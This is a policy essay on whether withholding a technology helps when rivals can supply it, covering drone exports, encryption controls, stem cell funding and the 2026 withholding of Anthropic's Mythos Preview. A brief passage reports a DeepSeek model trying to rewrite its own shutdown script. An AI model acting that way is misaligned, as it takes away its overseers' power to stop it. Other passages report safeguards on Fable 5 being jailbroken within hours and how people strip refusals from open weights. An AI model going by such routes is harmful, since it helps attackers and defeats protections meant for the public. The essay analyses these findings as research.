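The pattern of buyers has changed since the study's data ended. NATO members Poland, Romania, Croatia and Albania have ordered TB2s from Turkey, as have military governments in the Sahel. Turkey's rise has made armed drones easier to get for both democracies and non-democracies, so the eightfold gap is not a reliable description of today's market.

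### The American return

In July 2020, the Trump administration announced that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour, including Reapers and Predators, as if they were in the less restricted Category II. Kimball (2020) notes in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* that the change followed years of lobbying by American arms manufacturers. The administration soon approved sales to Taiwan and the UAE.

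The Biden administration kept the new rule but paused the Emirati sale, and the talks later stalled. The sale was part of a $23 billion package that also included F-35 fighters. CNAS found that the United States rarely exported armed drones even after the rule changed. Experts quoted in The Wire China's *The Drone Dealer* (2021) said the new American policy would do little to stop China's momentum. They were right that the policy would do little, but Chinese sales had already peaked in 2014, and by 2021 Turkey had become the largest supplier. Turkish competition appears to have taken more business from China than the American return to the market did.

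In September 2025, the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft. CNAS (2017) had recommended something similar. An American official said the aim was to stop ceding the market to Turkey and China, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*.

The largest potential sale was to Saudi Arabia. Breaking Defense (2025) reported in May that a package under discussion could include as many as 200 drones, and the September change cleared the way for a Saudi request for more than 100. As of November 2026, Drone Wars still listed no American armed drones in Saudi service or on order. In September, Saudi naval personnel had completed a course on flying the Turkish Akinci.

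DroneXL's claim that the United States "never got back in" to the Gulf market is a little too strong, because Qatar signed a deal for eight MQ-9Bs in May 2025. But that deal came before the rule changed, and it added to the Turkish drones that Qatar had bought seven years earlier and still has.

American sales have grown elsewhere. By July 2026, the manufacturer had signed MQ-9B deals worth $12 billion, according to Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI*. Its customers include Britain, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Germany, India and Poland, mostly rich allies who were never likely to buy from China. Poland, which operates 24 Turkish TB2s, has also ordered MQ-9Bs to replace Reapers it had leased. Drone Wars mentions no country that cancelled a Turkish or Chinese order to buy American.

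The evidence so far is that re-entry has added drones to the world without displacing many. When the first reinterpretation was new, E-International Relations' *Kill Empowerment* predicted that it would probably bring more drones into the global market. The evidence counts against the fourth premise of the vacuum argument, that a leader keeps worse suppliers out by taking part. It is less clear that re-entry would have had the same effect in 2012, when Turkey had no armed drones to sell and Saudi Arabia had not yet ordered any from China.

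Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the regime for drones could make it easier to justify relaxing it for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles, which militaries also use more and more.

### Would China and Turkey have sold drones anyway?

China and Turkey both had their own reasons to build armed drones. In *China's Drone Diplomacy*, Fiala traces Chinese exports partly to a domestic industrial strategy that stressed unmanned systems and let state-owned firms occupy a niche in the arms market. The Turkish army received its first six TB2s in March 2016 and was using them against Kurdish PKK militants by September, before any foreign customer had bought one. A government that has paid to develop a weapon for its own use usually wants to spread the cost by exporting it.

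Many of Turkey's customers were also never potential buyers of a Reaper. Kuwait agreed to pay $370 million for 18 TB2s, or about $21 million each. Croatia paid about $95 million for six, or $16 million each, including weapons, training and maintenance. The United States priced Qatar's eight MQ-9Bs and their equipment at up to $1.96 billion, or up to $245 million each. The packages differ, so the comparison is rough, but a more than tenfold difference in price makes the American drone too expensive for Togo, Djibouti or Burkina Faso. Turkey's sales to these countries created a new market rather than replacing anything Washington had withheld.

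Even rich buyers may prefer more than one supplier. Alhurra reports that Gulf states looked for ways to depend less on the United States for protection after Iran damaged their infrastructure in the recent war, and that Turkish weapons appealed to them for that reason. They would probably have bought some Turkish drones whatever the United States had offered.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Turkey. Protothema's *Revealed*, a summary of a British newspaper investigation, describes how Turkey got around an American export ban on armed drones with the help of a missile component first developed in Britain. If Washington had agreed to sell it Reapers, Turkey might have had less reason to develop the TB2, or might have developed it later. A refusal can therefore create a new competitor as well as send customers to an existing one.

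Gulf orders may also have helped Chinese manufacturers establish themselves. The UAE flew Wing Loongs in Yemen and Libya, which gave later buyers a combat record to look at, though nobody has measured how much this mattered.

The evidence suggests that the replacement rate differs widely by customer. For Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Jordan, it was close to complete when measured by purchases, but lower when measured by working drones. For democratic allies such as India, it was low for a decade. Counting all of the roughly 63 Turkish and Chinese sales since 2018 as replacements would repeat the error in the Norland example of including a rival's other customers. These differences affect the break-even calculation. If a Chinese drone did twice as much harm as an American one, refusing the Gulf states probably increased harm, while refusing a democracy reduced it if that country then went without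 drones.

### Encryption exports in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it. Each bit added to the key's length doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper would have to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, which computers in the 1990s could search. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, and a 128-bit key has far too many to search.

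The US government feared that strong encryption would hide the messages of foreign governments and criminals. Until 1996, it classed products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, and companies needed State Department approval to export them. Late that year, the Clinton administration moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, companies could then export products with keys of up to 56 bits if they submitted a plan to develop products with *key recovery*, which lets someone other than the user obtain the key.

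Foreign companies faced weaker limits. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. They found the products by posting requests on internet mailing lists, reading trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searching the web. At least 167 of the 805 used strong algorithms with keys longer than 56 bits. Earlier tests of products the researchers had bought or downloaded suggested that foreign and American products were of about the same quality on average.

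In one of their examples, a foreign firm supplied only the strong encryption that an American product lacked. The export versions of some American web browsers were limited to 40-bit keys. Baltimore Technologies, based in London, sold a program that ran alongside such a browser and sent its traffic through 128-bit encryption.

Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, used the same opening to build a larger business. It offered German banks stronger encryption than they could get in browsers from Netscape or Microsoft. By 1998, it had half the European market for internet banking software, and encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue. An advisory committee to the US president cited Brokat as a warning that American firms could lose whole markets over one missing feature.

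The survey is weaker evidence of replacement than it appears. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that opposed the controls, paid for part of it. The survey counted products, not how many people bought them, and some of the increase came from better searching. Mexico's total, for example, rose from one to six because the team found a company it had missed. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledged that explaining the growth would require economic data, including data on the spread of the internet, which was increasing demand for encryption everywhere.

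A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency found that American software still dominated world markets. Where strong encryption was unavailable, customers mostly kept choosing American products. The study also suggested that export controls may have discouraged American firms from improving the security of their general-purpose software. So for some years, the main effect of the controls may have been to keep many people using weak encryption. That would mean that the replacement rate was low and that the policy was partly achieving its aim, while leaving ordinary users less secure.

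Foreign supply nevertheless became a strong political argument. A Senate bill in 1999 would have allowed the export of strong encryption as soon as foreign products matched it. It did not become law, but the administration announced a much looser policy that September and put it into effect on 14 January 2000. The government would still review products before sale, require reports afterwards, and keep the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armies and "nations of concern", according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* says that the 1999 count arguably helped bring about the change.

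Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer, repeated the exercise with two colleagues in 2016, when some officials wanted to require access for the police. They found 865 encryption products, 546 of them (63 percent) from outside the United States. The foreign share had been about 41 percent in 1997, but the two surveys used different methods, so the trend is uncertain. Still, foreign developers held a large share 16 years after American companies became free to compete with them, which suggests that many of the products counted in 1999 would have existed without the export controls.

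### Federal money for stem cell research

On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would not pay for research on human embryonic stem cell lines derived after that date. A *line* is a population of cells that a laboratory keeps growing from one original sample, and deriving a new line usually destroyed an embryo. President Obama's administration lifted the restriction in March 2009. Researchers could use private or state money throughout. Furman, Murray and Stern point out in an early version of *Growing Stem Cells* that the policy also opened the first federal funding for such research, on some of the older lines. It was therefore a conditional offer of support, much milder than a ban.

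In the published version (2012), the three economists measured the effect using *difference-in-differences*. They used citations to track research that built on earlier discoveries, then compared American work on embryonic stem cells with how it would have developed without the policy, which they estimated from research the policy did not affect. Suppose American output in a similar, unrestricted field doubled from 100 papers to 200, while output on embryonic stem cells rose from 100 to 125. Stem cell output would have grown by 25 percent but fallen 37.5 percent short of the expected 200 papers.

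Those figures are invented, but they are close to the economists' estimate that American output fell 35 to 40 percent below the expected level. The think tank ITIF (2012) used the result to argue that private money does not make up for cuts in federal research funding. But the shortfall was concentrated in the first two years, and Furman and colleagues found that researchers at elite American institutions, and Americans who worked with foreign partners, led the recovery after 2003.

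Other researchers doubt that there was much of a decline. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012) reported an "unaltered high level of contribution" from the United States over the decade. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) compared the field with other stem cell research and with a branch of genetics, and found no significant overall effect after a brief early lag. These findings conflict less with reports of a decline than they seem to, because a country can contribute a great deal and still contribute less than it otherwise would have, and a ten-year total can hide a two-year dip.

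None of these estimates is a replacement rate, because a shortfall in American papers shows what the United States lost but not whether anyone else produced more as a result. Many countries with more liberal rules went on funding the research, and they might have done so even if the US government had funded it fully.

The clearest replacement came from inside the United States. In 2004, California set aside $3 billion over ten years for stem cell research in response to the federal restrictions. *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding* compares the state's later output with that of a "synthetic" California, a weighted mix of other states, and estimates a gain of 20 percent in stem cell publications, with little change in their average quality. California worked under American law and answered to American voters, so it was hardly a rival with worse values.

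Fear of foreign rivals was still intense, and part of it was based on a fraud. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk claimed to have derived stem cells matched to individual patients. According to *Differential Impact of Science Policy*, the news caused a stir among American scientists about how restrictive their own policy was. Investigators later found that he had fabricated the result. A leader that abandons its restraint because a rival seems to be ahead needs to check that the rival has done what it claims.

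### What makes replacement likely

Other suppliers filled the gap fastest where customers already wanted the product and could pay for it. Customers with an urgent need accept a less familiar supplier, and sometimes a worse product. Saudi Arabia and the UAE had large budgets and were at war in Yemen from 2015. German banks wanted to put their services online but could not do so safely with 40-bit keys.

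They also need someone who can sell to them. China had not joined the missile regime. Turkey had, but it could still export the TB2 because the drone's payload falls below the regime's threshold. A numerical limit gives manufacturers a reason to design products just under it, and the rule restrains less as those products become more useful. In 1996, every major producer of encryption controlled exports to some extent, but the controls differed enough in strictness for a firm like Brokat to take advantage.

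The cost of entry affects how soon such suppliers appear. Entering the encryption market was cheap because the methods were public. At least 36 of the foreign products in the 1999 survey used Blowfish, an algorithm Schneier had designed and published. The Mexican company the survey team discovered had started in 1996 and was soon selling strong encryption in three countries. Making armed drones required an aircraft industry and government backing, and only a few countries entered the export market. Entering the markets for nuclear reactors and advanced AI chips costs even more.

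When entering a market costs little, a refused customer can more easily find another seller, which raises the replacement rate. But many sellers would have entered the market even without the refusal, so their total sales are weak evidence of what it caused. The best evidence comes from tracking what the refused customers bought, when they bought it, and whether it worked, as one can with Jordan's six Chinese drones.

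Politics can stop buyers from turning to another supplier, even a capable one. Only two of the eleven countries that bought Chinese armed drones by 2019 were democracies. Some American allies waited years for the Reaper and others bought from Israel, but few bought from China. Poland and Romania did order a cheap alternative from Turkey, a fellow NATO member.

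## How long the gap lasts: AI models kept from release

Even if other suppliers eventually replace everything a leader withholds, they need time to do it. The refusal can still reduce harm if people use that time to repair weaknesses or write rules. AI is a good field for measuring this delay because testers can give a withheld model and its later rivals the same tasks and count the months until a rival matches it.

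In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released the middle two in May and August and the largest on 5 November. It used the delay to work with outside researchers on misuse and on detecting machine-written text. On 22 August, two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version of the largest model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The gap between OpenAI's announcement and a public version of the largest model was therefore a little over six months, and people could download that version for eleven weeks before OpenAI released its own.

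In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Nobody could tell whether the delay had helped or the model had never been very dangerous. The same uncertainty applies to the much more capable models of 2026.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage the company's own systems. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave access only to organisations that maintain important software.

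OpenAI released a near rival to the model, GPT-5.5, to the public the same month, with safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found GPT-5.5 to be among the strongest it had seen. According to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, and AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one developer. Anthropic's decision was only weeks old, so OpenAI had not built GPT-5.5 in response to it, and the release does not count towards the replacement rate. But it did shorten the time that Anthropic's decision could keep such abilities scarce.

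Anthropic itself kept this class of model from the public for only nine weeks, until it released Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees (Wheatley, 2026, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*).

The reasons for the order are disputed. Officials had told Anthropic about a *jailbreak*, a way to make a model answer requests that its safeguards should block. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the order a "misunderstanding". Xander Davies of AISI had written on 9 June that his team got past Fable 5's safeguards within a few hours, though at first only for single questions. After two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out harmful multi-step tasks. The Wall Street Journal, which Wheatley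 cites, instead traced the government's alarm to Amazon, whose researchers had obtained information useful for cyberattacks and whose chief executive had telephoned the treasury secretary. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said the White House had first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and that Anthropic's chief executive had declined.

The government lifted the order after 18 days. That may be long enough for a developer to repair a safeguard, but it gives everyone else little time to secure their software.

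On 16 June, four days into the order, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security firms had found that it matched leading American models on some cybersecurity tests, at roughly half the running cost. GLM-5.2 was mostly supply that would have existed anyway, although the timing made it look as though a Chinese company had filled a gap that Washington had just created. Z.ai must have trained the model before the order, and customers could still use GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's older Opus 4.8. The Turkish drones sold to countries that could never have afforded a Reaper were also mostly supply of this kind.

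Z.ai announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. It withheld the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights appeared on the sharing site Hugging Face on 28 August, according to *GLM-5.3* (2026) in the German trade publication KIberblick. That was 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 185 days after Anthropic's staff began using it.

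### Measuring the lag

AISI published its first analysis of the lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026, before GLM-5.3 existed. The institute tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. It then looked for earlier closed models that had performed about as well and counted the months between the release dates.

The larger part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill. Eighteen needed a technical background but little knowledge of security. Another 25 suited people with one to three years' experience in security, 19 suited people with three to ten years, and eight suited experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched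 Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also used *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks in which a model must plan and carry out a long attack without help. One range imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was released.

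AISI has only a few ranges, so it treats them as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks. When a model stalls, the testers also cannot tell whether it lacks the security skill for that step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-guarded company.

Together, the results put the lag at four to seven months. AISI had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new estimate may be slightly too long because AISI did not tune its set-up to get the best performance from the open models.

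The open models were also much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $1,000 could pay for 11 runs with Opus, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek runs would not get as far. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Comparing release dates doesn't show this difference in cost, which may let attackers use a capability far more often once it is released as open weights than when only the leader sold it.

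The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached nearly the same estimate for GLM-5.2 with different tests. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026), while its general abilities were closer to those of GPT-5.2 (December 2025). That put it about four months behind in cybersecurity and six months behind overall. A leader that uses general benchmarks to estimate its head start in a dangerous field could easily overestimate it.

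### How soon others matched the jump

AISI warned that its result does not predict when open-weight models will match the jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April, because the models it used for comparison were older than that jump. CAISI's figures show the remaining gap. On ExploitBench, a test built from 41 known flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent, GPT-5.5 40.7 percent and Mythos Preview 57.2 percent. On a set of security puzzles, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3 percent, GPT-5.5 70.5 percent and Mythos Preview 65.6 percent.

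The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index of cyber ability. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. If open-weight models had kept following that trend four to seven months behind, they would have reached Mythos Preview's level 11 to 14 months after its announcement, between March and June 2027.

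They got close much sooner. CAISI found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had overtaken GLM-5.2 over the summer, scoring 32 percent. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, a little below the 57.2 percent CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. Z.ai and CAISI used different set-ups, and Z.ai's figure may be slightly high, since it gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24.4 percent where CAISI found 21.4. Lowering GLM-5.3's score by a similar amount would still leave it ahead of GPT-5.5.

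Epoch AI's index suggests a somewhat wider gap. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, score GLM-5.3 at 160, GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165, though they warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. So in late October, more than six months after Anthropic's announcement, the best open-weight model was still slightly behind the model Anthropic had withheld, and the best closed models had reached 171. The security company Irregular found in the same month that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though the leading closed models did better.

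Anthropic's own researchers had already written in September that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic sells closed models and had an interest in stressing the danger of an open competitor, but it was also conceding that its head start had lasted less than five months.

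Published estimates of the lag differ partly because they measure it between different dates. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry matched GLM-5.3 with closed models from March and April and counted the months to October. Counting instead to the release of the weights in August, as AISI did with the release dates of the models it tested, gives a lag of four to six months for the same scores.

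General ability shows the same effect. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that Moonshot's later Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because another 29 days had passed and the model had not changed.

| Estimate by | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag |
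|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 months at release |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 months at release |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Almost 7 months at release |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks | About 4 months at release |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months in October |
| Raschka | Kimi K3 | General ability | 95 days at release |
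| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General ability | 175 days at release |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days at release |

All these figures start from the day a developer made a closed model public or announced it. Laboratories use their models before then, as Anthropic did for six weeks with Mythos Preview, so their true lead is longer. That extra time helps outside defenders only if the laboratory shares the model or what it has learned from using the model.

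Withholding a model may itself lengthen the time rivals take to match it. Researchers at Graphistry, one of the firms that tested GLM-5.2, suggested that Z.ai had trained it on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment, and the suggestion remains unproven. But both of those models were on general sale, while only selected partners could collect outputs from Mythos Preview. A leader that sells access to everyone may therefore be helping its rivals catch up. This effect is missing from the vacuum argument, which rests on the assumption that rivals' progress is fixed.

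### What a delay is worth

How much harm a delay prevents depends on what people do with it. Suppose defenders know of 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software and fix half of the remaining ones every three months. After *t* months, 1,000 × (1/2)^(*t*/3) flaws are left.

| Months until attackers get the capability | Flaws still open |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 794 |
| 2 | 630 |
| 4 | 397 |
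| 6 | 250 |
| 10 | 99 |

If attackers then do harm each month in proportion to the number of open flaws, a six-month delay prevents three quarters of the total harm from these flaws, while a one-month delay prevents about a fifth. The early months of delay prevent the most harm because defenders fix more flaws when more are open. In this example, they fix 206 in the first month and 65 in the sixth.

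On these assumptions, a lag of ten months, the top of the range AISI measured for 2025, would leave 99 flaws open, while a lag of four months, the bottom of its 2026 range, would leave 397.

The speed of repair matters as much as the length of the delay. If defenders needed a year to fix half the flaws, 707 would still be open after six months. If they fixed nothing, the delay would spare people six months of attacks but leave them just as exposed when it ended. The example also ignores the new flaws that programmers add when they write code.

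### What defenders did with the months

Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The value of the delay depends on how many of these defenders fixed, which this figure does not measure.

Public records give some indirect evidence of repairs. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. Software makers often publish the record of a flaw together with its fix, so a rise in records probably reflects a rise in repairs, though not one for one. Some of the partners also described the results. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that the newest models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated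 Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

It is harder to say how much of this required a withheld model. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spent on running them. The startup AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems any better than the earlier tools.

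These doubts apply to finding flaws. Epoch AI concluded that the clear advance was in *exploit development*, turning a known flaw into a working attack. Attackers need this skill more than defenders do, because a defender can fix a flaw without exploiting it, but a working attack also helps defenders by proving that a flaw is real and showing which repairs are most urgent. If Epoch AI is right, Anthropic withheld the part of the capability that was worth more to attackers, and defenders without access to Mythos Preview could have done much of their searching for flaws with models already on sale. That would make the decision easier to justify than if the main advance had been in finding flaws.

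A fix also has to reach the people who use the software. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) draw attention to this delay in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers, users are still exposed to a flaw that the software's maker considers solved. A browser can update itself within days, but a hospital or a factory may run old software for years, so a five-month delay in a model's release may end before the fixes reach them.

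### Would an open release in April have been "fine"?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, argued in the autumn of 2026 that people had exaggerated the danger. He thought that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected there would have been more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a new level of risk. As evidence he cited GLM-5.3, which he thought had reached the same capability threshold, and said that little seemed to have changed more than a month after its weights came out.

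On 30 October, Lambert (2026) revisited his earlier view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* In the intervening weeks, companies had disclosed so many critical flaws that people in the field had begun to speak of "Black October". Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. He now expected a forced and expensive change in how the whole industry maintains software, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for that. He also conceded that he should have given more credit to people in the AI safety community who had warned of instability without predicting collapse.

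Lambert still had reasons to think that others had overstated the danger. In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos Preview. No such disaster had followed the release of GLM-5.3. Lambert pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and that an intruder needs several other things to go right. A surge in disclosures can also be a good sign, since it shows that people are finding and repairing flaws.

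A weakness in his argument is that GLM-5.3 came out after defenders had been working for nearly five months, so we can't infer much from a calm September about what an open release in April would have done. Perhaps September was calm because of the delay. In the example of the 1,000 flaws, about 340 would still have been unfixed on 28 August.

An open release would have given the model to every defender, including the volunteers and small firms that Glasswing left out, so they might have repaired software faster. But to keep total harm the same as in the example, they would have had to fix half the open flaws every month instead of every three months. A threefold increase seems unlikely when so much of the work is checking reports, testing repairs and waiting for users to install them. However, the example makes the crude assumption that harm rises in proportion to the number of open flaws.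 If most attackers need only one way in, closing two thirds of the flaws might protect people much less than the example implies.

Lambert's comparison also does not match the choice Anthropic faced. Anthropic keeps its models' weights private, so its realistic alternative in April was to sell access to everyone and rely on safeguards. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5, and sceptics noted that no catastrophe followed. This is some evidence that Anthropic could have done the same, but it is not conclusive, because GPT-5.5 was considerably weaker at exploit development. When Anthropic released a model of this class in June, AISI's team needed only hours to get past its safeguards for single questions. But few attackers have that team's skill, and Anthropic can cut off customers who misuse a model.

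Withholding the model from general release in April meant that the public waited nine weeks to use such a model through Anthropic's safeguards, and nearly five months to download a similar one and run it without supervision. The delay for attackers was closer to five months if the safeguards on Fable 5 mostly held, and closer to nine weeks if skilled attackers got around them easily.

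## Whether the new suppliers hold different values

By the end of August 2026, anyone could download a Chinese model nearly as good at hacking as the one Anthropic had withheld in April. How much that matters depends on whether the replacement supplier has worse values and whether the difference affects outcomes, which are the second and third premises of the vacuum argument. Both premises are hard to test because "different values" can mean at least four things.

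### Four meanings of "different values"

Suppose a rival of Norland, the invented leader in drone-swarm software, starts selling a similar product with fewer limits on its use. Its behaviour could have any of these explanations:

| What differs | How the rival would think or act | What might change its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | It wants its allies to win their wars, whatever the cost to civilians. | Probably only a change of government |
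| Tolerance of risk | It also wants to spare civilians, but it sells after a week of tests where Norland would take a year. | A serious accident, or better evidence of danger |
| Customers | It sells to governments that Norland turns away. | An agreement on who may buy |
| Incentives or laws | Its managers want what Norland's want, but they need the money and no law restrains them. | A new law, or another source of income |

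The last row is really a difference in incentives, not values. Norland's own managers would soon do the same if they ran the rival firm. A leader that mistakes a rival's incentives for its values may conclude that it has to outcompete the rival, when a rule that applied to both would have been enough.

These explanations are easy to confuse when one sees only a supplier's sales. China's early drone customers were mostly non-democracies, for example, but China may have sold to them because the United States had left them without a seller, not because it preferred them.

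AI developers state very similar aims. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, describes itself in terms an American laboratory could have used, as a team exploring artificial general intelligence that wants to spread the technology through "openness, transparency, and security".

The clearest difference in aims is political. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher who studies Chinese technology policy, notes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). The US government's testing centre, CAISI, compares models by a "CCP alignment score", where CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party. A user in Brazil who asks about Taiwan may therefore get an answer shaped by Chinese censorship. This is a real drawback, but it has little to do with whether the model will help somebody break into a hospital's network,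 so Premise 2 can be true of political speech and false of cyberattacks.

### How a supplier's values reach the user

A supplier's values affect a customer only if the supplier keeps some control over the product or has changed the product itself. An aircraft exporter keeps a good deal of control. It can write conditions into the contract, as the United States did when it required France to ask permission before deploying armed Reapers. It can also train the pilots and supply the spare parts, and a buyer who breaks the conditions may lose that support.

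The developer of a hosted AI model has even more control, because every request passes through its computers. Most of that control disappears when the developer publishes the weights, and people who download them get the model without the provider's filters. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI found that one of DeepSeek's models tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12 percent of tests with the provider's filters active and in 40 percent without them.

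A licence does come with the weights, but it can only restrict use legally. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes the terms for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Some businesses that sell access to the model must sign a separate agreement, and large products built on it must carry Moonshot's branding. These conditions protect Moonshot's income and name. They don't apply to internal use, and a criminal would ignore them anyway.

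Trained refusals also come with a published model, because they are part of the weights, but users can remove them. Suppose 1,000 people try to use a model for attacks. On the leader's hosted service, refusals and monitoring stop 900 of them, so 100 succeed. A rival publishes a model with refusals that would also stop 90 percent of attempts. If 300 of the 1,000 can remove the refusals, or know where to find a copy without them, all 300 succeed. The refusals stop 630 of the other 700, so 70 more succeed. The rival's model therefore leads to 370 successful attacks, compared with 100 on the leader's service.

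If harm is proportional to successful attacks, the replacement does 3.7 times as much harm as the leader's supply. Withholding would then reduce harm only if others replaced less than 27 percent of the leader's supply. If the rival had trained no refusals, all 1,000 attacks would succeed and the threshold would fall to 10 percent. So a rival's care in training still matters, mostly for casual users, but in this example publishing the weights does a lot of damage even if the rival is otherwise exactly as careful as the leader.

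A developer can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that removing its refusals does not make that knowledge available. Somebody could still train the knowledge in, but that takes data, computing power and expertise.

### Evidence that Chinese developers are less careful

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 includes the most detailed public tests of the model's safeguards. CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI also gave the model ten tasks that involved building a working exploit over as many as 300 steps, without any openly malicious framing, and it never refused. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested, but less often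 than other Chinese models.

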